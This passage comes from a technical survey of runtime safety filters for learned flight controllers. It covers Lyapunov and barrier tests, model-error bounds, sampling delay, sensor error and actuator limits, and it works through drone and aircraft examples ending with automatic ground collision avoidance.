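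The ordinary test tolerates a fair amount of this error. If d is zero and α = 0.5, V still falls at every state except the goal as long as the drone's response is less than 30 per cent weaker or less than 76 per cent stronger than the model predicts. Beyond either limit, V can rise at some states at any distance from the goal.

An unknown payload combines both kinds of error. Suppose the drone picks up a load that raises its mass by 30 per cent, and the flight software still adds thrust for the old mass. The real acceleration is then

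v′ = 0.77u − 2.26.

The drone's response is 23 per cent weaker. The ordinary test could tolerate that alone, but the missing lift also acts as a constant disturbance of 2.26 metres per second squared. If the controller issues the weakest commands that pass the test, the drone settles 5.9 metres below its target.

### Where the error bound comes from

Wei and colleagues stress that the guarantee is only as certain as the bound on the model error. If the bound holds with 95 per cent probability, so does the guarantee. They treat finding the bound as a separate problem.

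Sometimes physical or operating limits supply a bound on the model error. An operator may forbid flights in winds above a certain speed, and a gripper can lift only so much. Wei and colleagues note that if an unknown quantity such as payload enters V′ linearly, checking the decrease condition at the extremes of its range is enough. However, a fixed bound has to cover the worst conditions, so the filter is needlessly cautious in all others.

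Data can tighten the bound. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from noisy measurements, together with a standard deviation σ for each prediction. σ is small near the measurements and grows away from them. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use one to learn the difference between a rough physical model and the real machine. Their decrease test for a fixed controller is

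V(predicted next state) + Lβσ < V(x) − M.

L is the steepest slope of V, and β is the number of standard deviations by which the prediction may be wrong. M accounts for the gaps between the grid points where the program runs the test.

The method starts with a controller that is stable in a small region. From the states and actions known to be safe, the program picks the pair where the model's prediction is least certain, drives the machine there and measures the result. This reduces σ, the model's uncertainty, so more states pass the stability test and the region grows. The program also updates the controller to improve performance. It tries an uncertain action only if the upper bound on the Lyapunov function V at the next state is low enough to keep the machine inside the region.

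The method was tested on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to keep it from falling beyond a certain angle. The initial model had too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the region where stability was proven was much larger than at the start, and a neural network controller brought the pendulum upright far better than the initial controller. The pendulum never fell during learning.

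In the theorem, β grows with the amount of data so that all predictions stay within their bounds at once with high probability. This made the bounds too cautious to be practical, so Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 in the experiment, which therefore lacks the theorem's joint guarantee. At any single state, a normally distributed error exceeds two standard deviations about one time in twenty. If a flight depended on 100 independent predictions, the chance that all of them were within the bound would be under 1 per cent. The true risk is lower, because neighbouring predictions are far from independent and a large error does not always raise V.

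Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* describes UPSi, a filter that instead uses an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained on the same task. Where data are scarce, the networks tend to disagree. UPSi classifies a state and action as "certain" if the random noise that the networks predict, rather than their disagreement, accounts for a large enough share of the total variance. It then searches for a plan whose possible trajectories all stay within the safety limits and the set of certain states and actions.

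UPSi has no Lyapunov test. Its predicted sets contained all 100,000 trajectories of a simulated cart balancing a pole, though the calculation assumed that the noise limit and some smoothness constants were known. In learning experiments on a pendulum, the cart and a drone, UPSi broke the limits less often than an earlier neural network filter without the certainty requirement. Those experiments used simplified calculations that void the formal guarantee, as the paper acknowledges. The guarantee also assumes that the networks are unbiased wherever their predictions agree. Networks trained only on flights in still air could make similar predictions in wind that are all wrong.

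A Lyapunov filter could also require the state to be in the certain set, accepting an action only if V falls and the model is reliable at that state. The two requirements may conflict when the machine has to cross unfamiliar states to return to its goal.

### Testing an action against many models

If wind or payload can change suddenly, a filter can test each action against several possible models. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a barrier test.

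The software stores a bank of models with different values for wind, drag and payload. At every step, each model predicts the latest motion from the previous state and command. The software adds up each model's errors over the last few steps and keeps all models whose total is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest. Raising the tolerance from zero to a very large value expands this set from the best model alone to the entire bank. The filter looks for the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition under every remaining model.

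AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the chosen action satisfies the barrier condition for the real machine if at least one of the remaining models does not overestimate safety, as measured by the barrier, and some action satisfies all the conditions at once. The bank does not have to contain the true model. But the software cannot determine how large the tolerance must be to keep such a model, so they chose the tolerance by experiment.

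In one simulation, a quadrotor descended through five narrow gates to a goal. The wind reversed three times without warning, and an unknown payload raised the mass by 30 per cent. The bank held 11,341 models, none with exactly the right wind, drag or payload, and the software compared them over the last tenth of a second. The table gives the percentage of 26 random starts that succeeded.

| Filter | No collision | Goal reached | Both |
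|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true wind, drag and payload | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model bank | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive estimate with a shrinking margin | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Fast adaptive estimate (L1 method) | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Fixed worst-case margin | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model, no margin | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The filter with the fixed worst-case margin avoided collisions by climbing out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and staying out. The three adaptive filters estimated an unknown force but did not model how the payload weakens the motors, whereas the bank included payload. The bank's advantage therefore reflects its better description of the error as well as its method of choosing models. The three adaptive filters collided only after they found no permitted action near an obstacle and sent the unfiltered command instead, so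 a better fallback might have prevented some of the collisions.

Raising the tolerance increased the typical closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres. On a real 2.1-series Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, the filter used 250,000 models of the horizontal force. It avoided the obstacle in all eight flights in wind from a fan, while a filter with a fixed model broke the limit in six of eight.

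The same idea works for V if the software replaces each barrier condition with a decrease test. In the height-hold example, suppose the remaining models have d = −0.7, 0 and 0.7. At one metre above the target height, the tests require u ≤ 0.2, u ≤ −0.5 and u ≤ −1.2, and the last condition implies the other two. V is the same function in every test, so it does not jump when the set of models changes.

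Stability also requires all the models to share a goal state. A quadrotor must lean into a side wind to hover in one place, so if V is zero only when the drone is level, the drone cannot both hold its position and bring V to zero. The barrier filter does not have this problem, because an obstacle stays in the same place whatever the wind. A Lyapunov filter would have to either shift the goal with the estimated wind or leave some error, as in the input-to-state bound.

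### Bounds from recent prediction errors

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. If a model has made 99 predictions on data it was not trained on, its next error has at least a 90 per cent probability of being no larger than the 90th smallest of those 99 errors. This holds for any model, provided that the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Errors in flight are not exchangeable, because a gust affects many predictions in a row and the wind may change during the flight.

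*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) gives recent errors more weight to reduce this problem. A small neural network learns the acceleration missing from the model during flight and updates about twice a second. The software recalculates the bound on the network's error ten times a second, and a barrier filter running at 100 hertz guards against every acceleration within that bound.

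In simulation, the robot had to follow a circle entirely inside a forbidden sphere, so the filter had to act constantly. The disturbance alternately pulled the robot towards the centre and pushed it away. Pan and colleagues also flew a 38-gram quadrotor on a figure-eight course around two obstacles in a fan wind of 7.6 metres per second. They aimed for a bound that held 60 per cent of the time in simulation and 90 per cent in flight. The table gives the average distance from the edge of the forbidden region, where a small distance means little caution, and the share of time spent inside the region.

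| Filter | Simulation: distance / time inside | Wind flights: distance / time inside |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin | 1.59 m / 0% | 0.27 m / 0.06% |
| Adaptive, with a linear model of the disturbance | 0.28 m / 42.5% | 0.06 m / 53.1% |
| Network trained during the run | 0.36 m / 0% | 0.16 m / 0.38% |
| Network trained beforehand | 0.16 m / 0% | 0.12 m / 1.38% |
| Network trained during the run, strict error bound | 2.62 m / 0% | – |

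The learned correction gave a much better compromise than either alternative. But the vehicle still entered the forbidden region, although Pan and colleagues describe safety as preserved. It entered by around half a centimetre when the network started training after about 20 seconds of flight, and by about 12 centimetres when training started after 4 seconds.

The 60 per cent coverage target also means little as a safety guarantee, since a bound that fails on two steps in five fails about 40 times a second at 100 steps a second. The simulated robot stayed safe because many of these failures were small or in harmless directions. Coverage was below target for about the first ten seconds, when the software had few errors to learn from.

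Pan and colleagues approximate the missing acceleration from differences between successive speeds. The strict bound in the last row avoids this approximation by making assumptions about how fast the disturbance and the trajectory can change. With that bound, the robot kept even farther away than with the worst-case margin, which eliminated the benefit of learning.

The method carries over easily to a decrease test. The learned acceleration goes into a(x), and the error bound replaces δ. The Lyapunov filter for the height-hold drone would need only the value of the learned correction, because V′ contains the action directly. A filter with a barrier on position also needs the correction's slopes, because it has to apply the barrier condition twice to bring in the action.

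### Adjusting the threshold during operation

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the filter when its predictions are wrong. They use a reachability test with a learned safety value, like that of Nakamura and colleagues. After each step, the margin tends to grow if the safety value falls below its predicted value by more than the current margin, and tends to shrink otherwise. The filter switches to a learned safe policy when the predicted value minus the margin is too low.

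This rule does not assume exchangeability. In the long run, the share of steps on which the margin fails approaches a chosen target, which was 20 per cent in one experiment. Over a run of 600 steps, the theorem allows about 137 failures if the method starts at its target. After a long series of good predictions, the margin can fail about 25 times in a row before the rule forces a switch.

A simulated car was trained at constant speed and then tested with random changes in speed and steering. Over 16 runs of about 600 steps each, the learned safety value fell below its limit on an average of 2.4 steps per run with an adaptive filter, 3.4 with a fixed-threshold filter, and 17.8 without a filter. In a harder task with 1,000 steps per run, the adaptive filter reduced the number of steps below the limit from 140 to between 20 and 54, depending on the target. But the car reached only about one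 goal per run with either filter, compared with almost six without one.

Both the theorem and these counts rely on the learned safety value. The software checks whether the network's estimate at one step agrees with its estimate at the next. If both estimates miss a hazard, they agree and the margin does not grow.

A guarantee that holds on average is of limited use for avoiding obstacles, because one failure can cause a crash, but it could be more useful for making V decrease. At α = 0.5 and ten samples a second, the discrete test requires V to fall by at least 4.9 per cent at each step. If V does so on four steps out of five, it still shrinks in the long run as long as it grows by less than about 22 per cent on each of the other steps. A designer would have to prove that V stays within that limit on growth and that a run of failed steps cannot carry the machine out of the certified region.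 Huriot and colleagues do not consider this case.

### A Lyapunov filter for aerospace control

Fewer papers combine adaptive margins with a Lyapunov test. *Stability Enhancement in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Control Lyapunov Function* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SAC-CLF, which filters a learned controller with a quadratic program and adjusts the decrease test during operation. The paper tests the method on a standard nonlinear system and on satellite attitude control.

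V comes from linearising the machine around its goal and designing the optimal linear controller for a quadratic cost. V is the remaining cost under that controller, which is a quadratic function of the error. The quadratic program allows slack in the decrease test and penalises abrupt changes of command to spare the actuators.

To deal with unknown forces, the software compares how fast V should have fallen with how fast it did, and tightens or loosens the constraint accordingly. In a simple version for the height-hold drone, the filter permits u = −0.6, predicts V′ = −0.6 and measures V′ = +0.1. Adding the difference of 0.7 to the next prediction changes the test to u ≤ −1.2, which is exactly the right correction for this updraught.

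However, the same correction would be wrong if the drone were one metre too low. The updraught would then lower V by 0.7 per second, so the software should subtract 0.7 instead of adding it. An estimate of the force would be correct both above and below the target. *Safe reinforcement learning for aerospace control via model-relaxed lyapunov stability* (2026), a later paper from Beihang University on the same framework, takes this approach. A Gaussian process learns the missing dynamics while the machine runs, and the margin in the Lyapunov constraint grows or shrinks with the Gaussian process's uncertainty. The paper reports better robustness and faster learning than conventional Lyapunov control and standard reinforcement learning.

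These are filters in the strict sense because they test whether V decreases, so their results apply directly. Their guarantees are weaker than the name suggests. Chen and colleagues prove that the error stays within a sublevel set, but only for an idealised machine without disturbances, and slack in the decrease test can remove even that guarantee. A correction based on measured errors also comes after the error has acted, so a sudden gust has its full effect until the estimate adjusts.

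### Choosing the margin when the data are incomplete

If the margin is too large, the filter rejects good commands. With δ = 0.7, it would block a command of −1 for the motionless drone one metre too high, although this command brings the drone down well in calm air. When the real disturbance exceeds the margin, the exponential guarantee no longer holds, but some protection remains because the input-to-state bound weakens gradually as the excess grows. A barrier condition with too small a margin may fail right at an obstacle.

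The largest error in the flight records can be too small a value for δ, because those records come mostly from normal operation and the filter matters most outside it. Under u = −p − v, a drone that starts one metre too high never descends faster than 0.55 metres per second, whereas one that starts ten metres too high reaches 5.5 metres per second. A quadrotor that sinks this fast can fly into its own downwash and lose thrust. A thousand hours of one-metre corrections would not include this loss of thrust, because the drone would never descend fast enough.

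A good filter keeps the machine close to its goal, where the model is already accurate, so the machine gathers little data elsewhere. Berkenkamp and colleagues respond by taking measurements where the model is least certain, but only inside the region where stability has been proven. UPSi restricts the machine to states that resemble its data, which doesn't help after a gust has pushed it elsewhere. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process grows with distance from the data, but the rate depends on an assumption about how smooth the unknown forces are, and measurements near hover cannot confirm that assumption.

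Rare disturbances are hard to bound even in familiar states. If n independent samples contain no error above δ, the chance of such an error in each sample could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten minutes of flight at 100 hertz gives 60,000 samples, but if gusts last about two seconds, these amount to only about 300 independent ones. The chance of an error above δ could then be as high as 1 per cent in each two-second interval, or about one error every three or four minutes.

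For states without data, a designer needs either a physical limit on the model error or a rule for switching to a backup controller. The filter can also compare the measured change in V with the predicted change after every step and switch to the backup when the difference exceeds the margin. The backup then needs a region of attraction large enough for it to recover from the disturbance that exceeded δ. Sensor errors complicate the comparison because a wrong speed reading can look like a gust.

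## Sampling, delay, sensor error and actuator limits

A filter with exact equations of motion can still let V rise because its measurements are slightly old and slightly wrong. Its commands also reach the motors late, stay constant until the next sample, and may exceed what the motors can deliver.

### Holding a command between samples

At p = 1 and v = −0.5, the height-hold drone's upward command of 10 passed the continuous test but raised V from 0.75 to 1.75 within a tenth of a second. Differentiating V twice with u constant shows why:

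V″ = 2v² + 2pu + 3uv + 2u².

Over a short interval T, V changes by about V′T + ½V″T². The continuous test limits only V′, and the V′T term here is −0.075. The u² term in V″ adds u²T², which is 1. V falls for the first 3.6 milliseconds, returns to its starting value after about 7 milliseconds, and then rises.

The discrete test rejects this command because it checks V at the end of the interval. It does not check V partway through, but this omission is harmless for this drone. V″ is never below −0.63V, so if V rose above its starting value during the interval, it could not drop to 4.9 per cent below that value by the end. For other machines, the omission must be shown to be harmless separately.

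For most machines, nobody can write an exact formula for the state after one interval. *Sampled-Data Stabilization with Control Lyapunov Functions via Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2021) approximates that state by adding T times the present rate of change to the present state. With a quadratic V, the test is then a convex quadratic condition on u, which a standard solver can handle. In the example above, the approximation gives V = 1.63 instead of 1.75, so the test still rejects the command. But the approximate test accepts a command of 2, which lowers V only to 0.724 when the exact test requires 0.713 or less.

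Because of such errors, Taylor and colleagues prove *practical stability*, which means the machine settles within some distance of the goal. Faster sampling can make this distance as small as the designer likes. The proof covers machines that feedback can make linear, provided any remaining internal motion is stable. In simulations with limited sampling rates, their controller outperformed versions based on the continuous test.

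A small remaining error matters more near a wall than near a hover point. In *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023) treat the difference between the current state and the last sampled state as a disturbance. They show that faster sampling shrinks violations of a barrier condition but does not eliminate them. They therefore adjust each sampled command to satisfy a stricter condition.

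### How long a command can be held

A backup controller also holds each command constant between samples, so engineers have to account for the hold when they compute its safe region, as *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) does. For the drone's backup, u = −p − v, V falls over every hold of up to about 0.92 seconds. With longer holds, V rises from some states, but the drone still converges if the hold is shorter than 2 seconds.

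*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) describes policies trained to choose both a command and how long to hold it. A runtime monitor predicts a critical quantity, such as tilt, at the end of the hold. If the prediction exceeds a limit, a linear backup takes over and holds each command for the shortest interval. The monitor does not require the learned command to lower V. The Lyapunov guarantee covers only the backup, on the linearised machine and within its actuator limits.

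Under the backup controller, the matrix M maps the state at one sample to the state at the next. The function V = xᵀPx never rises from sample to sample if and only if xᵀ(P − MᵀPM)x is never negative. Haroon and colleagues confirmed numerically that this condition holds for a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, and a quadrotor in a vertical plane. A full quadrotor with twelve states failed the check at its shortest interval. The learned policy still kept it stable in simulation while holding commands for 0.30 seconds on average, but there is no proof of stability.

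On the three smaller machines, the policies held commands for 0.28 to 0.40 seconds on average. A conventional method that picks the longest hold for which V is predicted to fall fast enough gave holds of 0.08 to 0.21 seconds. The linear controller was unstable on all three machines when it used a fixed interval close to the policy's average. Haroon and colleagues conclude that adapting the interval to the state is what makes long holds safe. The comparison does not establish this, because the linear controller's gains were designed for continuous control, and gains designed for the longer hold might have worked at a fixed interval.

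### Commands that arrive late

Suppose the motors respond to a measurement a tenth of a second after it is taken. The drone is one metre too high and sinking at 0.4 metres per second, and the motors are still carrying out an earlier command of −4. The network proposes −4 again. At the measured state, b = p + 2v is 0.2, so pushing down lowers V, and the filter predicts V′ = −1.44.

By the time the new command takes effect, the old one has brought the drone to p = 0.94 and v = −0.8. Now b is −0.66, so pushing down raises V, and V′ is +1.78. In general, if x₀ is the measured state and x the state when the command takes effect, the prediction is wrong by

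[a(x) − a(x₀)] + [b(x) − b(x₀)]·u.

The error caused by delay grows with the distance the state has moved and with the size of the command, so aggressive controllers tolerate less delay. The rule u = −p − v keeps the drone stable with delays of up to 0.71 seconds. Doubling both gains, to u = −2p − 2v, lowers that limit to 0.52 seconds. Tsai and colleagues' certified controllers, whose proof does not account for delay, stayed safe in simulation with a delay of 60 milliseconds but not with 100.

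The remedy is to predict the state at the moment when the command will take effect. The software has a record of the commands it has already sent. For a delay d and an earlier command w, it computes

p + vd + ½wd² and v + wd,

and applies the test there. In the example, this gives p = 0.94 and v = −0.8, where the continuous test requires u to be at least −0.72, so the filter rejects −4. With an exact model and a constant delay, the usual guarantee holds from the moment the first tested command takes effect. Until then, V depends on commands already on their way.

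Delays vary in practice, which makes a drone's speed harder to predict. If the moment when one acceleration command replaces another is uncertain by 4 milliseconds, and the commands differ by 6 metres per second squared, the drone's speed is uncertain by 2.4 centimetres per second. Each additional command change that has yet to reach the motors adds to this uncertainty, so smooth commands make prediction more accurate.

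*Delay-Certified Readiness Barriers for Overactuated Multirotor Allocation Without Lipschitz Constants* (Silano, 2026) accounts for these variations in a filter for a six-rotor drone. Such a drone can produce the same total force and moment with many combinations of rotor speeds, but some leave a rotor almost stopped or already at full power, which prevents a quick response to a gust. A barrier test keeps the drone's "readiness", a measure of how quickly it can change its force and moment, above a set minimum.

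The earlier *Readiness Barrier Functions* (2026) handled delay by raising the readiness floor. Its worst-case constants were so cautious that the proof covered delays of only 0.63 milliseconds, although the filter tolerated 1 to 10 milliseconds in simulation. Silano instead computes the fastest and slowest speeds each rotor could reach across all possible command arrival times. These limits are easy to compute because more torque always makes a rotor faster. Each rotor's contribution to readiness rises and then falls with its speed, so readiness is lowest when every rotor is at one end of its speed range. The filter accepts a command only if this lowest value stays above the floor until the next sample. Otherwise, it blends the command with a fallback torque that is proved to pass.

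In simulations with delays of 10 milliseconds, give or take 2, this filter never let readiness fall below the floor. Ordinary prediction, which assumes the average delay, also worked in all 34 missions that stayed within the design limits. In 16 harder missions, ordinary prediction failed twice with cautious settings and every time with aggressive ones. When each rotor received its command at a slightly different moment, failures with the cautious settings rose from two to 11. The filter increased tracking error by 2 to 30 per cent in the harder missions. Its test took about 10 microseconds on a laptop-class processor.

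Part of this method would suit a decrease test. More upward thrust never gives the height-hold drone a lower height or upward speed, so the earliest and latest switching times give a rectangle that contains all its possible states. V is convex, so its largest value over that rectangle is at one of the four corners. A full quadrotor has twelve states, so there would be 4,096 corners, and rotation breaks the simple ordering between thrust and position.

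### A margin for an uncertain state

Sensor error also makes the filter test the wrong state, but the software cannot calculate the error from past commands. It needs a margin. For the drone with α = 0.5, the continuous test requires G ≤ 0, where

G = V′ + 0.5V = 0.5p² + 2.5pv + 1.5v² + (p + 2v)u.

Suppose the height reading is accurate to within ε₁ and the speed reading to within ε₂. Replacing p and v by the largest possible deviations shows that the true G can exceed the calculated one by at most

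|p + 2.5v + u|ε₁ + |2.5p + 3v + 2u|ε₂ + 0.5ε₁² + 2.5ε₁ε₂ + 1.5ε₂².

The filter adds this margin to G before testing. With errors of up to 5 centimetres in position and 10 centimetres per second in velocity, a drone that appears motionless one metre too high must accelerate downwards at 0.66 metres per second squared or more, instead of 0.5.

Unlike the margin for an unknown force, this one depends on the command u, because a strong command does more harm if the sign of b is wrong. At p = 1 and v = −0.5, every command used to pass, but now only those between about −1.7 and 1.0 do.

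The margin also does not vanish at the goal. If the drone appears motionless less than 20 centimetres from its target height, no command passes the filter, so the designer has to stop requiring a decrease in the Lyapunov function before the drone gets that close.

Rounding the state to a grid creates a similar error. Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, use a bound that covers both rounding and prediction errors. Let z be the grid point nearest to x, at most τ away, and let η bound the error in predicting the next state. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the steepest slopes of V, the dynamics and the policy. Then the true change in V is at most

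V(predicted next state from z) − V(z) + L_V η + L_V[L_f(1 + L_π) + 1]τ.

Rounding appears three times in the last term because it shifts the current state, the next state, and the policy's action. If the whole expression is negative, V decreases. The grid divides the state space rather than time, so the bound does not cover behavior between time samples.

Li and van Kampen used the bound to design a training penalty for a flight controller that learns as it flies. They dropped the error terms, which are constants and so do not affect the direction of training. The simplified penalty rewards a lower predicted V, but nothing checks the full inequality or blocks a command. In simulation, a vehicle flying at about 950 metres per second followed a reference angle of attack that swung between −10 and 10 degrees. One network output a pitch rate and another moved the control surface. For the first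 network, the penalty produced only "marginal improvements" in the decrease of V. Li and van Kampen attribute this partly to another training term that discourages abrupt actions, including some that would have lowered V.

### Correcting the policy's input

A filter with a bound on the sensor error can also give the learned controller a more cautious version of the measurement instead of changing its command. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, compared this approach with ordinary action filtering, using a barrier test. About 65 simulated delivery drones followed fixed routes that crossed and merged. Once a second, a learned policy commanded each drone to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Two drones coming within 100 metres of each other counted as a near-collision.

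The simulation corrupted the drones' satellite position readings by up to 60 metres along each axis and their speed readings by up to 2 metres per second, always in the way that best hid the danger. A number R between 0 and 1 set the severity. Both filters computed the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the readings, with the drones closer together and approaching faster. The action filter then replaced any command that failed the barrier condition in that situation. The observation filter passed that situation to the policy and used the resulting command.

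The action filter did not measurably change the number of near-collisions. The table shows near-collisions per simulated episode for the observation filter with an assumed severity of 0.7.

| Actual severity R | Uncorrected readings | Corrected readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei report that near-collisions fell from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per episode across the severities they tested, a reduction they put at 90 per cent. The average closest approach grew from 250 to 375 metres. With perfect readings, the correction appeared to do harm, with near-collisions rising from about two to about eight in the 100 episodes run at each setting. They attribute this increase to excessive caution, but it could be chance.

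The paper's explanation for the difference between the filters is that the barrier condition looks one second ahead, whereas the policy learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds. Overriding single commands breaks up those sequences. Giving more weight to closing speed in the barrier made the action filter intervene in harmless encounters, and at the highest weight the action filter did worse than no filter. The same change barely affected the observation filter.

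The result is weaker evidence against action filters in general. An action that satisfied the barrier condition was nearly always available, yet near-collisions continued, which suggests this hand-written condition described the danger poorly. The filter also had only three actions to choose from. Zongo and Wei note both limitations and point out that an action filter can offer a formal guarantee that does not depend on the policy.

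Correcting the input would be harder for a stability task than in traffic, where the dangerous direction is clear because closer is worse. A hovering drone with an uncertain height may be too high or too low. If the software always reported the higher value, the drone would settle below its target.

### When every available action fails

All these margins use up thrust. The drone that appears motionless one metre too high had to accelerate downwards at 0.66 metres per second squared to allow for sensor error. Allowing for an unknown force of up to 0.3 as well raises this to 0.96. If the motors can deliver only 1, only 0.04 is left. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) lists command limits and robustness margins as reasons its quadratic program may have no solution, and its stability theorem assumes that one exists.

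Even without margins, the test can require more than the actuators can deliver. Suppose |u| ≤ 1, and the drone is two metres too high and climbing at 1 metre per second. Then V = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, so at α = 0.5 the test requires u ≤ −2.125, and every available command fails. Yet the drone is in no real danger. If it follows u = −p − v, clipped to the motors' limits, it pushes down at full strength for two seconds. V rises to 7.15, falls to 6.25 when the drone stops climbing, and reaches 3 after the two seconds. After that, the motors stay within their limits and V decays as e^(−t).

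With the same limits, the unstable system x′ = x + u cannot recover from x = 1.2, because x grows whatever the controller does. The decrease test fails there too, so a failed test alone does not show whether recovery is possible.

For the drone, the problem is V. Lowering α would not help, because even the best available command makes V rise at a rate of 1. The function W = ln cosh(p + v) + ½v², used earlier to show that the one-neuron controller always recovers, is a better choice. Full downward acceleration at the same state makes W fall at a rate of 1, and at every state except the goal, some command within the limits lowers W. When the drone is far away, W grows in proportion to height, while V grows with the square of the height. If an engineer ignores the motors' limits when choosing the function, the filter will reject recoverable states.

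The required decay rate must also be achievable within the actuator limits. A drone that starts at rest 10,000 metres from its target needs about 200 seconds to return if its acceleration is limited to 1 metre per second squared. Exponential decay at α = 0.5 would require V to fall from 100 million to 1 in 37 seconds. *Concave Comparison Functions for Accelerating Constrained Lyapunov Decay* (2025) therefore requires V to fall at a lower proportional rate far from the goal and a higher one close to it, with examples on a pendulum and a quadrotor's attitude.

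Many designs keep their V and relax the test instead. *Vision-based Underwater Formation Control With Input Saturations via Barrier Lyapunov Functions* (2026) shows that its decrease condition always has a solution if the thrusters have no limits, and adds a penalised slack variable for when they do. *Control Lyapunov Functions for Underactuated Soft Robots* (2026) does the same. For the drone, the relaxed program would push down at full strength, which is the right response. For x′ = x + u, it would also return an answer, but x would keep growing.

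*Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (Osinenko, 2026) adjusts V itself during operation. The machine is a simulated cart with a pole, driven by a motor that can push with at most 12 newtons. At each sample, the program chooses a force within that limit and predicts the state at the end of the hold. It then searches for new values of V's 101 parameters that make V low enough at the predicted state. The required drop depends on the machine's distance from its goal, and V cannot go below zero, so the program cannot keep meeting the requirement indefinitely by adjusting V if the state fails to converge.

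But suitable parameters may not exist. Osinenko gives the example of the system x′ = x + u with V = θx² and the controller u = −2θx, where θ must lie between 0.1 and 1. The controller stabilises the system at θ = 0.75. At θ = 0.1 the command is too weak to do so, and V would fall only if θ dropped below its allowed range. The cart and pole passed the decrease checks from all 600 sampled starting states, but the simulations had no sensor noise, actuator lag or model error. The stability proof covers only the sampling instants unless the designer also bounds the motion between them.

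### Corrupted commands

An attacker may also alter the command between the filter and the machine. Wang, Tasneem and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Control Lyapunov Function-based Quadratic Program for Quadrotors Under Cyberattacks*, add a growing margin to the decrease test of a quadrotor that has already lost two opposite rotors. In the notation used here, the margin is close to |b|e^ρ, and ρ increases at a rate proportional to |b|. Since |b| tends to stay large while the drone is off course, the filter's corrections grow until they outweigh the false signal.

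In simulation, two steadily growing false signals entered the control commands after ten seconds. With the conventional controller, the drone lost control and crashed. With the new test, it kept hovering, but at a height of about 0.2 metres instead of the target of zero. Wang and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded even if the attack grows exponentially.

The proof assumes that commands can grow as well, and the quadratic program contains no actuator limits. Because ρ never decreases, sensor noise can gradually raise it even without an attack. Once ρ is large, the correction switches between strongly upward and strongly downward whenever b changes sign. A flight computer that holds such a command for a whole sample period T can raise V by about u²T², as the upward command of 10 did.

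## Runtime filters in aviation practice and certification

A search found no approved aircraft function that relies on a Lyapunov filter around a learned controller. The overrides that have flown longest respond to a predicted collision or to a limit on quantities such as speed and load. Barrier filters have been used on a full-size jet, but with a human pilot giving the commands.

| Override | Source of the commands | What triggers it | Where it has run |
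|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ground collision avoidance | Human pilot | A predicted collision with the ground | F-16s since 2014, F-35s since 2019 |
| X-62A safety trips | Experimental controllers, including learned ones | Any of more than 200 limits | Research flights |
| Guardrails | Human pilot | A barrier test | Five research flights in 2024 |
| US Air Force space autonomy program | Learned satellite controllers | Barrier and switching tests | Simulations and laboratories |

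### Automatic ground collision avoidance

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 (about 5,200 to 2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds while the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

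Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and takes over when it predicts a collision. Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) quotes another requirement from the system's development, that the recovery must not harm the pilot or the aircraft.

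These requirements favour a late, firm intervention. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second. It loses 100 metres of height in the second it needs to roll its wings level. It then pulls up at 5 g, following an arc with a radius of about 1,000 metres, and loses another 134 metres before it stops descending. An override can therefore wait until the aircraft is about 235 metres above the terrain, plus a margin for error.

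Auto GCAS has no goal state and lets the pilot dive as long as a recovery remains possible. A Lyapunov filter would need one, such as level flight at 3,000 metres, and would start correcting the pilot at the beginning of the dive, because the Lyapunov function V would be rising. Among the filters for learned controllers, Auto GCAS is most similar to the Simplex and predictive designs.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so one may be older. According to the laboratory, 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these, which implies that it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 fatalities.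 The saves are strong evidence that a runtime override can work in service, but they do not show how often the system intervened needlessly or failed to intervene.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

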